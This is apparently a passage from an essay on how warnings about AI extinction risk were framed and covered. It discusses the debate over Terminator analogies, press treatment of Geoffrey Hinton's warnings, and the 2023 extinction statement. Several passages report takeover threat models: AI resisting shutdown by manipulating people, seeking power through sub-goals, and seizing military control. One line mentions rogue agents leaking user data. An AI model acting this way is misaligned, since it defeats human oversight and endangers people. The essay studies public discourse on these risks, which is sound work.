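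Matthews's article is a good example of what can go wrong. According to skluug, it wrongly claimed that, in the film, people had built Skynet to slaughter people. Most of the article was about two scenarios from *What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019). In the first, a slow catastrophe, society pursues goals that are easy to measure at the expense of more important ones. In the second, which is more abrupt, AI systems that seek influence come into conflict with people. Matthews took "influence" to mean the kind of persuasion a company founder uses on investors, but Christiano had meant it to include control of the military.

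Carl Shulman complained in the comments on Christiano's post that its phrasing misled readers into thinking no robot armies would seize control, and cited the Vox article as proof. Christiano agreed that the article was mistaken, said his own word choice had probably contributed, and wrote that his second scenario "really is more like Terminator". He could not tell whether the misunderstanding had led to the article's theme or the other way round. The sympathetic Vox journalist had removed robots from a scenario that had room for them, the reverse of what newspapers had done when they added robots to the story of the Cambridge centre. A commenter under skluug's post, evidently Matthews, admitted to not having seen the film for a while.

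skluug also thought that advocates were wasting free publicity. The philosopher Toby Ord had recalled on another podcast that two asteroid films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, made a splash at about the time that work on asteroid defence won political support. But Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating this success with other risks, and his example is a poor test of what films can do, because people had also seen news reports of a real comet hitting Jupiter.

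A month after skluug's post, Yglesias (2022) defended a narrower comparison in *The case for Terminator analogies*. He accepted that fights between androids take up most of the first two films, and that someone who remembers only the fights will think a person who compares AI risk to *The Terminator* is an idiot who is afraid of a strong android in a leather jacket. He wrote that the useful part happens offscreen, when Skynet starts a nuclear war. He also thought the series was right about the politics. In the second film the heroine tries to prevent Skynet by destroying the research that led to it, but the third reveals that she only delayed it. He concluded that sabotage, or a ban in one country, would leave rival militaries to carry on, so somebody has to work out how to make such a system safe.

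Yglesias also noticed that AI researchers who dismissed the danger disliked the films. He quoted a BBC article that compared the films' influence to the effect of *Jaws* on people's opinions of sharks, and in which a Facebook researcher said of uncontrollable AI that "that's not going to happen". Yglesias took the researchers' annoyance as evidence that worried researchers should embrace the films. That doesn't quite follow, since a film can make people afraid of the wrong thing. The researchers in the BBC article, like the roboticists before them, were complaining that the films frightened people. Yglesias was less sure that any of this mattered, and conceded that the need to reach the mass public was not obvious to him.

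### Objections and concessions

The objection about time travel was the easiest to answer. skluug agreed that time travel was a key reason serious people scorn the film, but doubted that anyone who asks if AI risk is like the film wants to know whether an AI will send a cyborg back in time to kill someone.

The war in the films is a more serious problem for the comparison. People and machines fight on fairly equal terms, and the machines never do anything particularly clever, whereas humans might have no chance against a superintelligence. skluug replied that this would make AI risk "worse than Terminator". Several commenters still objected, because they thought the film teaches audiences that the danger lies in androids and that brave people can defeat them.

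The comparison also leaves out catastrophes in which AI doesn't rebel. In Christiano's slow scenario, people gradually lose the ability to steer society while everything still looks fine by the measures they use. Wei Dai, commenting on the same post, added others, such as AI-driven persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane, and feared that readers would remember one vivid story as the only thing to worry about. skluug accepted that *The Terminator* fits only one family of scenarios, in which a single AI quickly becomes capable enough to endanger humanity. Soares's broom, like any single story, has the same limitation.

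One commenter under skluug's post feared that listeners would think the speaker had got the worry from a film, much as steven0461 had on LessWrong in 2009. The commenter expected engineers and policy staff to react worse than the general public, because their jobs select for practical people and many were already sceptical. Their dismissal matters most to the argument for silence, but the commenter named nobody the comparison had put off. Another commenter, who had often explained AI risk to people, found that the film made the danger feel more real to them and seldom made it less plausible.

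LeCun, a leading AI researcher, comes closest to such dismissal because he rejected the concern in an article with the Terminator in its title. But his reasons were about how engineers would design and correct a machine's objectives, and they did not depend on the film.

In a follow-up post, skluug conceded that the charge of dishonesty now seemed too idealistic, since whether one thing is "like" another is partly a matter of opinion and a short pitch leaves no time for qualifications. skluug also admitted that the original post should have made clear that it was only about AI with the wrong goals, because mass surveillance or biased software looks nothing like Skynet. skluug thought the post's most glaring omission was the robots, because people who hear the comparison are likely to picture an android trampling on skulls, when ideally they would picture researchers working on a technical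 problem.

But skluug still preferred the film comparison to the alternatives. skluug thought a takeover by humanoid robots was unlikely, but people could at least imagine it, whereas a comparison to Philip Morris might leave them with no picture at all. For skluug, the choice also depended on how hard the problem was. If a few charities and universities could solve it, advocates could concentrate on engineers, but if it needed public money on the scale of the Apollo programme, ordinary voters would have to understand it. skluug accepted that experts might have to agree first, as they had on climate change.

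### Answering the question

Suppose that a civil servant with five minutes to spare asks an AI safety researcher, "Is it like *Terminator*?"

If a civil servant asks whether the risk is like The Terminator, the researcher can say no and explain that the problem is a capable system with a badly specified goal, not robots with guns. This answer rules out androids and time travel, and reassures a practical listener that the researcher isn't treating a film as evidence. It also leaves room for Christiano's slow catastrophe. But the civil servant may then ask how a badly specified goal could kill anybody. A full answer involves a machine that resists being switched off and takes control of things people need, which the civil servant may well recognise as the film's plot. If the researcher avoids that answer to avoid the comparison, the civil servant may conclude that the subject is faulty software.

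The researcher can instead say yes, the risk is like the film, and explain which part, roughly as in a sample conversation that Yglesias wrote. The worry is that an AI could do what Skynet does when it is assigned to defend the country and decides that humanity is the threat, not that androids will carry shotguns. The civil servant immediately understands that everyone's life is at stake, and won't confuse the subject with biased algorithms or lost jobs. But a listener who remembers only the fights will keep picturing them, and one who already suspected that the field was silly has just heard an expert agree that it is like an action film. The researcher also has to spend some of the five minutes explaining that a superintelligence would probably not lose to a human resistance.

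Yglesias answers yes but immediately rules out the androids, so his answer includes much of what someone answering no would say. He and Piper disagree partly about which half of the answer should come first. Starting with no makes sense if the civil servant is likely to stop listening because the idea sounds ridiculous, and starting with yes does if the greater danger is that it sounds dull. Yglesias and skluug argued from their own sense of how people react, and neither offered a test of the two answers on an audience.

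## How the press received Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, 2023 to 2026

In 2009 the AAAI panel could treat alarm about AI as coming from outside the field. But Geoffrey Hinton, who began warning the public in 2023, had helped to invent the technology. As a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, he took up neural networks, systems that learn skills by analysing data, when few researchers believed in them. His supervisor told him to drop the subject before it ruined his career. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto built a network that learned to recognise flowers, dogs and cars in photographs, and Google bought their company for $44 million. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the leading prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

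Reporters covering Hinton's warnings were hearing from an expert who had only recently become concerned about AI risk, not a long-standing campaigner. He had signed the mild open letter of January 2015, but he said in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* that he had "always kind of ignored" the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity. He changed his mind after PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke was funny.

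### Leaving Google

*The New York Times* reported on 1 May 2023 that Hinton had quit Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. Metz wrote in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that part of him now regretted his life's work. Hinton consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Until 2022 he had thought that neural networks handled language less well than people do, but larger systems had made him suspect that they were in some ways better than the brain. He asked readers to take the difference between current AI and AI five years earlier and "propagate it forwards".

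Metz made no film references. Hinton mentioned "robot soldiers", but he meant actual weapons, which he opposed. He also recalled that he used to justify his work by paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb. Metz put misinformation and lost jobs first among the dangers, and placed the risk to humanity "somewhere down the line".

The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* went further into that last risk. Hinton described a "nightmare scenario" in which someone like Vladimir Putin lets robots set their own sub-goals, and the robots eventually decide that they need more power. He also thought digital minds might overtake human ones because many copies of a system can learn separately and share what they learn instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had found out. In 2012 the BBC had illustrated its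 story about the Cambridge centre with a picture of the Terminator. This time it used a video of its interview with Hinton and kept to his argument, even though he had brought up robots himself.

CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* and Fortune (2023) also carried photographs of Hinton. The *Daily Mirror*, a British tabloid, presented him as a roboticist in its headline, "ROBOT PIONEER: NOW I'M AFRAID", but the article underneath (Bucktin, 2023) reported his words straight, quoting his advice that companies should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it.

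In his column for *The Independent*, *The Killer Robots Are Coming! But We Seem To Be Indifferent*, Dorrell introduced Hinton's resignation by recalling the T-1000, the shape-shifting robot of the second Terminator film. He wrote that the films had been near the front of his mind since he started experimenting with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Dorrell reduced the warnings to killer robots but did not ridicule them, since he used the robots to complain that people were not worried enough.

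Some of the coverage was outright mockery. *Godfather of AI attacked by coffee machine* (2023), on the British satirical site NewsBiscuit, had Hinton leaving Google after several office appliances attacked him. In the article, a lift quotes the line about becoming Death that people associate with Oppenheimer, then announces the second floor, and HAL 9000 is Google's head of AI. Such jokes depend on readers already knowing the news, and satirists make similar ones about subjects that everyone takes seriously.

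### From *60 Minutes* to the Senate

In October 2023 Scott Pelley interviewed Hinton on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. According to the transcript in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Pelley asked whether humanity knew what it was doing, and Hinton said no. When Pelley asked why people could not just switch off a malevolent system, Hinton replied that it would have learned how to manipulate them from Machiavelli and every novel ever written. When Pelley asked why machines would want to take over, Hinton said it might not happen, but "it's not clear we can stop them ever wanting to". The robots in the programme were playing football in a Google laboratory, to illustrate how a network learns from success and failure.

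Other outlets brought up the Terminator when they reported the interview. Fox News put "'Terminator' tech" in its headline, much as it had in 2012 for the Cambridge centre. But it quoted Hinton at length and then asked four commentators for their views. One wanted Congress to pass safeguards, and another thought that new methods for examining the inside of AI systems made a takeover less likely. The sports and culture site OutKick was jokier. Its article *Godfather of Artificial Intelligence Warns Humans To Stop Messing With Killer Robots* warned of a "Terminator-like situation", which combines reduction with some ridicule, and then told readers that maybe they should listen to "the guy who brought artificial intelligence to the mainstream". The writer took Hinton's side because of his standing, although the argument for staying out of the press implies that killer robots and jokes should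 have led the writer to dismiss him.

Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, jointly with John Hopfield. University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world* collected respectful coverage from Britain and Canada, though a university has reason to leave out unfavorable coverage. Hinton told *The Independent* that he had dropped out of physics after a year because he couldn't do the mathematics, and he stressed to *The Globe and Mail* that AI would do "tremendous good". The prize was for his early work on neural networks, not for his warnings, but reporters could now introduce him as a Nobel laureate. Shein (2025), in *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*, introduced him that way when reporting his suggestion at an industry conference that developers give AI something like a mother's instincts.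 Shein reported the proposal seriously, although it would have been easy to mock.

In an April 2025 CBS interview, which Fortune also covered, Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to want to kill the people raising it. The entertainment site LADbible wrote that such worries were not confined to films about killer robots. It reported his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI replaces humanity, and remarked that nobody would want to bet the farm on those odds.

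Politicians were listening too. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing on the dangers of AI for senators of both parties, with Hinton and Max Tegmark among the speakers (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Ten days later, an article in *Fortune* described how an AI might derive sub-goals that make it want to get rid of people, even without a bad actor (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Its picture showed Hinton talking to journalists at the Capitol. The senators who held the briefing had not dismissed his argument, though the invitation to speak doesn't prove that he persuaded any of them.

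The technology site The Next Web was openly incredulous in its 2012 report on the Cambridge centre. In late September 2026, its article *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported without a joke that Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic expected the automation of AI research might set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had predicted. A portrait of Hinton illustrated the article. His reputation can't account for the whole difference, since fourteen years had passed and the site's staff had presumably changed. Journalists also had real incidents to write about by then. The day before Ma's article, *Fortune* had reported that rogue OpenAI agents had leaked images belonging to ChatGPT users.

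Coverage that November was close to reverent. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, found "chilling" messages in the talks that Hinton and Paul Christiano gave at the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto. In the headline of *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*, TechRadar described Hinton as "saying what we've all been thinking". Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* for Channel 4 News, used the mocking nickname "Doomer Dario" for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rather than for Hinton, and she went on to call Amodei's warnings astonishing.

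### The critics, and Hinton's replies

Hinton's credentials carried the least weight against LeCun, who had won the same award for the same body of work. In June 2023 LeCun told the BBC that talk of an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous". The headline of Taylor (2023), *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, contrasted the phrase with a survey of chief executives. LeCun had a reason for his words, though they sound like ridicule. Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* quoted him as saying that the idea of AI taking over was "a projection of human nature on machines".

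Hinton's account of sub-goals is a reply to this, whether or not he intended it. Like Russell's coffee robot, a machine without human nature could still seek power as a step towards some other goal. In Hinton's BBC example of May 2023, a bad actor first had to give robots the ability to set sub-goals. By 2026 he thought no bad actor was necessary, which makes the reply stronger. LeCun's answer in the 2019 debate with Russell, that competent engineers would build in safeguards, would still apply. He and Hinton disagree mainly about how far engineers can be trusted to do so.

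The dispute grew sharper that autumn. Andrew Ng, whose joke about Mars had made him the best-known mocker of the concern, told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks to bring in regulation that would shut out competitors. In posts that VentureBeat reproduced, LeCun boasted that his company, Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk", then said that lying was a big word he hadn't used. He accepted that some technology leaders were genuinely worried, but thought they were wrong and had "an unwarranted superiority complex". Hinton responded publicly to both. Ng's accusation did not fit Hinton well, since he had left Google five months earlier and had just joined Bengio and 22 other experts in proposing that companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The quarrel stayed friendly enough that Ng posted a photograph of himself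 at Hinton's retirement party.

Other researchers complained that Hinton's warnings drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. When he resigned, the Science Media Centre, which sends journalists comments from experts, published the views of fifteen British academics in *expert reaction to Geoffrey Hinton quits google over risks posed by AI*. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford said GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT, would not "crawl out of the computer and take over the world", and worried about fake news in the coming elections. Noel Sharkey of Sheffield saw no evidence that AI would rise up against people, but thought Hinton "absolutely right" about how people misuse it, and pointed to racial and gender bias in policing and job advertising. Michael Cook of King's College London wanted people to ask why a few companies could develop AI without guardrails.

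Most of these objections were about GPT-4, whereas Hinton was worried about its successors. He had told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people. He also talked about present harms, and on *60 Minutes* he listed unemployment, fake news, and bias in hiring and policing before he mentioned an AI takeover. A fairer complaint is that reporters chose the takeover for their headlines.

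Several of the fifteen also argued that such models only predict likely words and have no grasp of meaning or truth. Hinton said on *60 Minutes* that it was "crazy" to conclude from this that they aren't intelligent, because predicting the next word accurately requires understanding the sentence. He illustrated this with a riddle about which rooms to repaint, given that yellow paint fades to white within a year. GPT-4 solved it and added a warning about mismatched colours that he had not thought of. None of the fifteen made fun of him. One was surprised by his change of heart, and others wanted his warning to alarm policymakers.

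Critics had a stronger case against Hinton's record as a forecaster. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, whose work involves much more than reading scans. On *60 Minutes* he made a more limited claim, that AI was already comparable with radiologists at understanding medical images. The radiology episode is a good reason to doubt his dates and his confidence about how technical advances will affect the world outside the laboratory, but it has less bearing on whether people could control a system more capable than they are. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked his predictions in 2026, Hinton answered in *The Guardian* that people were creating "alien beings". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that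 he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

By 2026, LeCun was complaining that too many people believed the warnings. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and said some high school students were depressed because they took the fears seriously. Atkinson and Ng had voiced a similar worry about policymakers a decade earlier.

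### Why reporters took him seriously

The simplest explanation for how the press received Hinton's warnings is his standing, and some journalists offered it themselves. The Associated Press's *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) called sounding the alarm about AI "a popular pastime" and named Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former statesman Henry Kissinger. It then said that insiders' concerns were attracting particular attention, and introduced Hinton.

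Hawking and Musk were at least as famous in 2014, and their fame was enough to get their photographs and warnings into the news. But neither was an AI researcher, so a think tank could give them a Luddite Award, and Selman could say that people who had worked in the field for decades knew better. Critics could not use Selman's argument against Hinton, whose signature on the extinction statement at the end of May 2023 carried the same expert authority. Yet expertise had not protected Russell from a Terminator picture in *The Times* in 2019. A founder of the field can expect a hearing from reporters, but so can another founder who disagrees, and LeCun's equal standing earned him equally respectful headlines for the opposite view.

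The arrival of ChatGPT probably explains much of the difference between Russell's treatment and Hinton's. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* put ChatGPT's audience at 100 million within two months. Readers who had watched a chatbot write computer code could imagine a capable machine without the help of a film. In the spring of 2023, before Hinton spoke, 19 current and former leaders of AAAI had also published a letter about the risks of AI. They included Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. This explanation is hard to separate from Hinton's standing, because the new language models also changed his mind, and he gave no comparable warning before them that would show how reporters might have treated it.

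Leaving a senior job at Google helped make Hinton news, but it was less of a sacrifice than some headlines implied. He told the BBC that he was 75 and it was time to retire. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he also denied leaving in order to attack Google, which he said on Twitter had "acted very responsibly". He thought his praise would be more credible once he no longer worked there, and the same reasoning applies to his warnings. But he had already told CBS in March 2023, while still at Google, that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, and that remark made news too. In 2026 reporters also took seriously warnings from scientists who still worked at OpenAI and Anthropic.

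Hinton also spoke plainly. In a talk at MIT, reported by MIT Sloan, he explained alignment as making sure that machines smarter than people still do what is good for people. He compared a system trained on huge amounts of data to a doctor who had seen 100 million patients. Plain language also has risks, and his talk of robot soldiers made OutKick's headline easier to write. Musk had been equally vivid when he said AI developers were summoning a demon, and reporters had joked about Satan and Halloween. Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub is easier to take seriously because tigers exist and do kill people.

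## How the 2023 extinction statement was received

More than 350 people, including Hinton, signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction, published on 30 May 2023. Two months earlier, people at a White House press briefing had laughed at much the same warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky.

In late March, Yudkowsky had argued in *TIME* that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. The Future of Life Institute had just released an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike.

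Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both warnings at the briefing on 30 March. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he began with the letter and got a sober answer about a government-wide process on AI. He then told Jean-Pierre that an expert from MIRI was predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked if she agreed that this did not sound good. People laughed, including Jean-Pierre, who told Doocy that his delivery was "quite something". He said, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She returned to describing the process. When he asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, she said the administration was taking the subject very seriously, but ended by thanking him "for the drama". The transcript marks laughter five times. The next reporter apologised for moving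 to "a little more serious topic", an American journalist whom Russia had detained.

This was ridicule, but it did not reduce the warning to killer robots. Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's prediction, and nobody mentioned a robot or a film, although the question about self-awareness may have been influenced by Skynet. Jean-Pierre's jokes were about Doocy's manner, so she may have been laughing at him more than at the warning. Asher's (2023) article in *The Independent*, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, put her laughter in the headline. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* treated the exchange as a policy story and described the White House as "largely on the sidelines" of a growing debate.

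### David Krueger and his colleagues

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, also began his *New Scientist* article that April, *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), with the laughter. He answered Doocy's question by writing that the worry was unfortunately not crazy, and asked why so many AI researchers dismissed it. He later initiated the extinction statement.

Krueger had met similar reactions among his colleagues for years. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls telling fellow students in Montreal over drinks that a superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", and that they looked at him as if he were crazy. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, attributed the concerns in the news to people reading "too much science fiction". Bengio also sent the research group an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's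 mild open letter of January 2015. Krueger replied that some distortion in the media was inevitable and "a small price to pay" for making people aware of the danger. The argument ran to 66 emails, but Bengio signed Krueger's statement eight years later.

Krueger has since told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, extinction was a taboo topic and researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. He said this had delayed public discussion by years. His testimony is better evidence of dismissal than most of the forum posts of 2009 and 2010, because he was working among the people whose help was needed. But the mockery he describes came from other researchers, not from newspapers, and he thinks the press helped. He says AI researchers were happy to ignore the problem until coverage of Bostrom's book annoyed them enough that they felt they had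 to defend themselves in public. If he is right, staying out of the press would have delayed the argument that eventually persuaded some of them. However, Krueger is a committed advocate recalling a dispute he thinks he won, and he can't know what his colleagues would have done without the coverage.

### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the statement. In 22 words, the signatories said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and they ranked it with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

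Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told *The New York Times* that the statement was short because listing 30 possible policies would have diluted its message. According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, the organisers also wanted the support of experts who disagreed about how AI might cause a disaster and how to prevent one. The statement described no scenario or machine, so it also gave journalists very little they could reduce to killer robots.

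The organisers also took care over the names. They first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached the leading AI companies, where some employees signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories included Hinton, Bengio, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, as well as AI professors from Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

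The list of signatories addressed two of the sources of silliness that Sandberg had identified, missing experts and low-status supporters. In a short preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety acknowledged that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and said it hoped the statement would help them overcome this. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such worries only in private. He thought even AI researchers wrongly believed that there were only a handful of "doomers". These accounts don't mention ridicule, but they describe people who kept quiet partly because they thought they were alone. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming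 extreme.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the one-sentence statement did not explain what the risks were, how severe they were or who should reduce them. Its brevity also let signatories interpret it differently. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who signed it, wrote on his blog that week that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI was a serious risk of roughly the same kind as pandemics and nuclear war, and the headlines surprised him.

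### Headlines without robots

Most of the headlines kept close to the statement's wording. Besides those in *The New York Times* and DW, they included Boyle's *AI poses 'extinction' risk, say experts* (2023) for the news agency AFP, Zahn's *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (2023) for ABC News, and MeriTalk's *Leading AI Experts Warn on Risk of Extinction*, on a site about government technology. Television viewers got the same message the next day from Good Morning America's *AI experts warn technology poses ‘risk of extinction’* (2023). Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) led with the head of OpenAI. Two more headlines cast doubt on the whole exercise: Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* hype, and Fast Company Middle East's *What is the real point of all these letters warning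 about AI?*

None of these nine headlines mentions a robot or the Terminator, whereas at least twelve of the sixteen stories from 2012 about the Cambridge centre featured the films. The two counts are not equivalent. The earlier one included pictures and passing references, and the 2023 headlines come from mostly American outlets and no British tabloids. Still, the *New York Times* article contained no film references either. The technology site The Verge illustrated its story, which TechYes reposted, with a picture of hands overlaid with neural network diagrams. The picture came from Better Images of AI, a project that offers editors alternatives to the usual robots.

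Journalists still had the Terminator films in mind. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), Mike Laws asked John Mecklin, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whether AI itself or its use in nuclear weapons should affect the Bulletin's Doomsday Clock, and apologized for thinking of Skynet. Neither man dismissed the question because of the reference, and Mecklin also used Skynet as shorthand for a superintelligence that threatens humanity, explaining that experts disagreed about whether and when one would exist.

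Cruder coverage also continued. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI risk movement, quotes a headline from the period about "evil superhuman AI robots" rising up like the Terminator. She also describes the June 2023 cover of *TIME*, which printed "The End of Humanity" with the letters A and I highlighted. The headline used killer-robot imagery, but neither it nor the cover mocked the people giving the warning. Yann LeCun, who had not signed the statement, remained openly scornful.

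### What officials said

On 30 May, the day the statement came out, a reporter whom Jean-Pierre called Peter, probably Doocy again, asked her whether Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk on a level with nuclear war and pandemics. According to that day's White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she answered that the country had to reduce AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities, and that companies had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. She did not say whether Biden agreed. She also attributed the letter to "Elon Musk and CEOs", though Musk signed the March letter and does not appear among the notable names in the Center's press release. The transcript marks no laughter in this exchange.

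A day later, another reporter asked National Security Council spokesman John Kirby whether the council took the warning seriously. Kirby said AI held both promise and peril, and added, "we're taking this extremely seriously", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) for 31 May. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, noted with relief in *AI #14* that this time "no one laughed".

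The mood at the briefings changed more between March and May than the official answers did. Jean-Pierre had already said in March that the administration was taking AI very seriously, and in May neither she nor Kirby endorsed the claim about extinction. Doocy's question had also changed, from one man's prediction in its starkest form to a warning from hundreds of experts that compared the risk with familiar dangers. Between the two briefings, Hinton had left Google, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had met Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris. The briefings fit the organisers' theory that respected names and sober wording would prevent laughter, but they can't show which of these changes affected the mood.

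Some American officials had used strong language about AI before the statement. In April Jen Easterly, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, called it "the biggest issue that we're going to deal with this century". MeriTalk reported that she compared it with nuclear weapons, which governments had controlled and had no incentive to use.

In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded to the statement by writing on Twitter that the government was looking very carefully at the issue. That November he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned in a joint declaration of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In the EU, which was already negotiating its AI law, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the whole statement in her annual address to the European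 Parliament in September. Two of Europe's most senior politicians therefore associated themselves with the subject within six months of the statement, which is evidence against the argument that ridicule, such as the laughter in March, makes officials reluctant to do so.

### From silliness to motives

Many of the statement's critics argued that it served the companies whose leaders had signed it, or that it distracted people from harms AI was already causing, rather than that it was silly.

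Fortune made both complaints. Its writer thought the lack of detail had attracted executives such as Altman, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything that might limit their choices later. The writer was sceptical about extinction but did not rule it out, and argued that AI's risks could be serious for society without being existential, citing propaganda and bias as examples that people could already observe. Popular Science reported similar objections from critics, who listed exploited labour, stolen data and the energy and other resources that AI consumes.

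Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, mocked the warnings in a tweet that Goudarzi (2023) cited in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She compared them to someone screaming "Look a monster!" to distract people from what the companies were doing. She suggested behaving like Scooby-Doo, the cartoon dog whose friends pull the mask off the monster and find an ordinary crook. The journalists who joked about Cambridge's "boffins" had presented them as eccentric and harmless, whereas Bender was accusing powerful people of deceiving the public.

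Companies did have something to gain. Altman supported a licensing system for makers of the largest models, which could make it harder for smaller companies to compete. Roose remarked that it was unusual for executives to warn about a technology they were racing to build. They also gave up little by signing, since the statement contained no call to stop development.

But many of the signatories do not fit this explanation. Krueger, who initiated the statement, was an academic, as were Bengio and Russell, and Hinton had left his company. Their argument was also older than OpenAI or Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claimed in 2024 that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who had posted there early on. Weiss-Blatt quotes this as a boast, but if it is accurate, some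 executives had encountered the worry long before it could have been a marketing strategy. In any case, people can profit from a true warning. Their interests are a good reason to check their claims and be careful about the rules they propose, but are weak evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

Hendrycks answered the criticism that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by saying that governments and companies should deal with both kinds of risk. According to the press release, it was crucial to address the harms people were already experiencing, and he named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate dangers. He also pointed out that few people had been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Researchers later ran experiments to test whether talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms.

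On 1 June Democracy Now! brought the two sides together in a broadcast with Bengio, Max Tegmark and Tawana Petty, policy director of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against racism and sexism in AI systems. Laws asked Mecklin whether AI developers who raised the alarm were so different from the Manhattan Project veterans who founded the *Bulletin* after helping to build the atomic bomb. Mecklin thought the warnings would be useful if they persuaded governments to start managing the technology.

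Even Andrew Ng dropped the joke about Mars for a while. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his newsletter the week after the statement, he acknowledged that scientists he really respected had signed it. He said he still didn't understand how AI could cause extinction, and he called for a conversation about realistic risks. He kept this milder tone until that autumn, when he made accusations against the big companies.

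Schneier signed the statement but also became a critic. *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023), an essay published that autumn, describes several competing camps, the loudest being the "doomsayers", who imagine AI as an almost godlike power. It advises readers to infer people's motives from whether they talk about safety, ethics, security or economics.

Weiss-Blatt took this suspicion further. She thought journalists had been too credulous about AI risk and should explain who funded the organisations behind the warnings. Her examples included the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and a 2021 cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute worth more than half a billion dollars. This is a fair request, which journalists make of other lobbies. The complaint about credulity would have surprised AI risk researchers in 2012, when they worried that reporters would not take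 them seriously enough. Weiss-Blatt quoted the journalist Tom Chivers, who wrote that these communities had taken a "practically dystopian-science-fiction idea" and made people take it seriously.

### The fear of success

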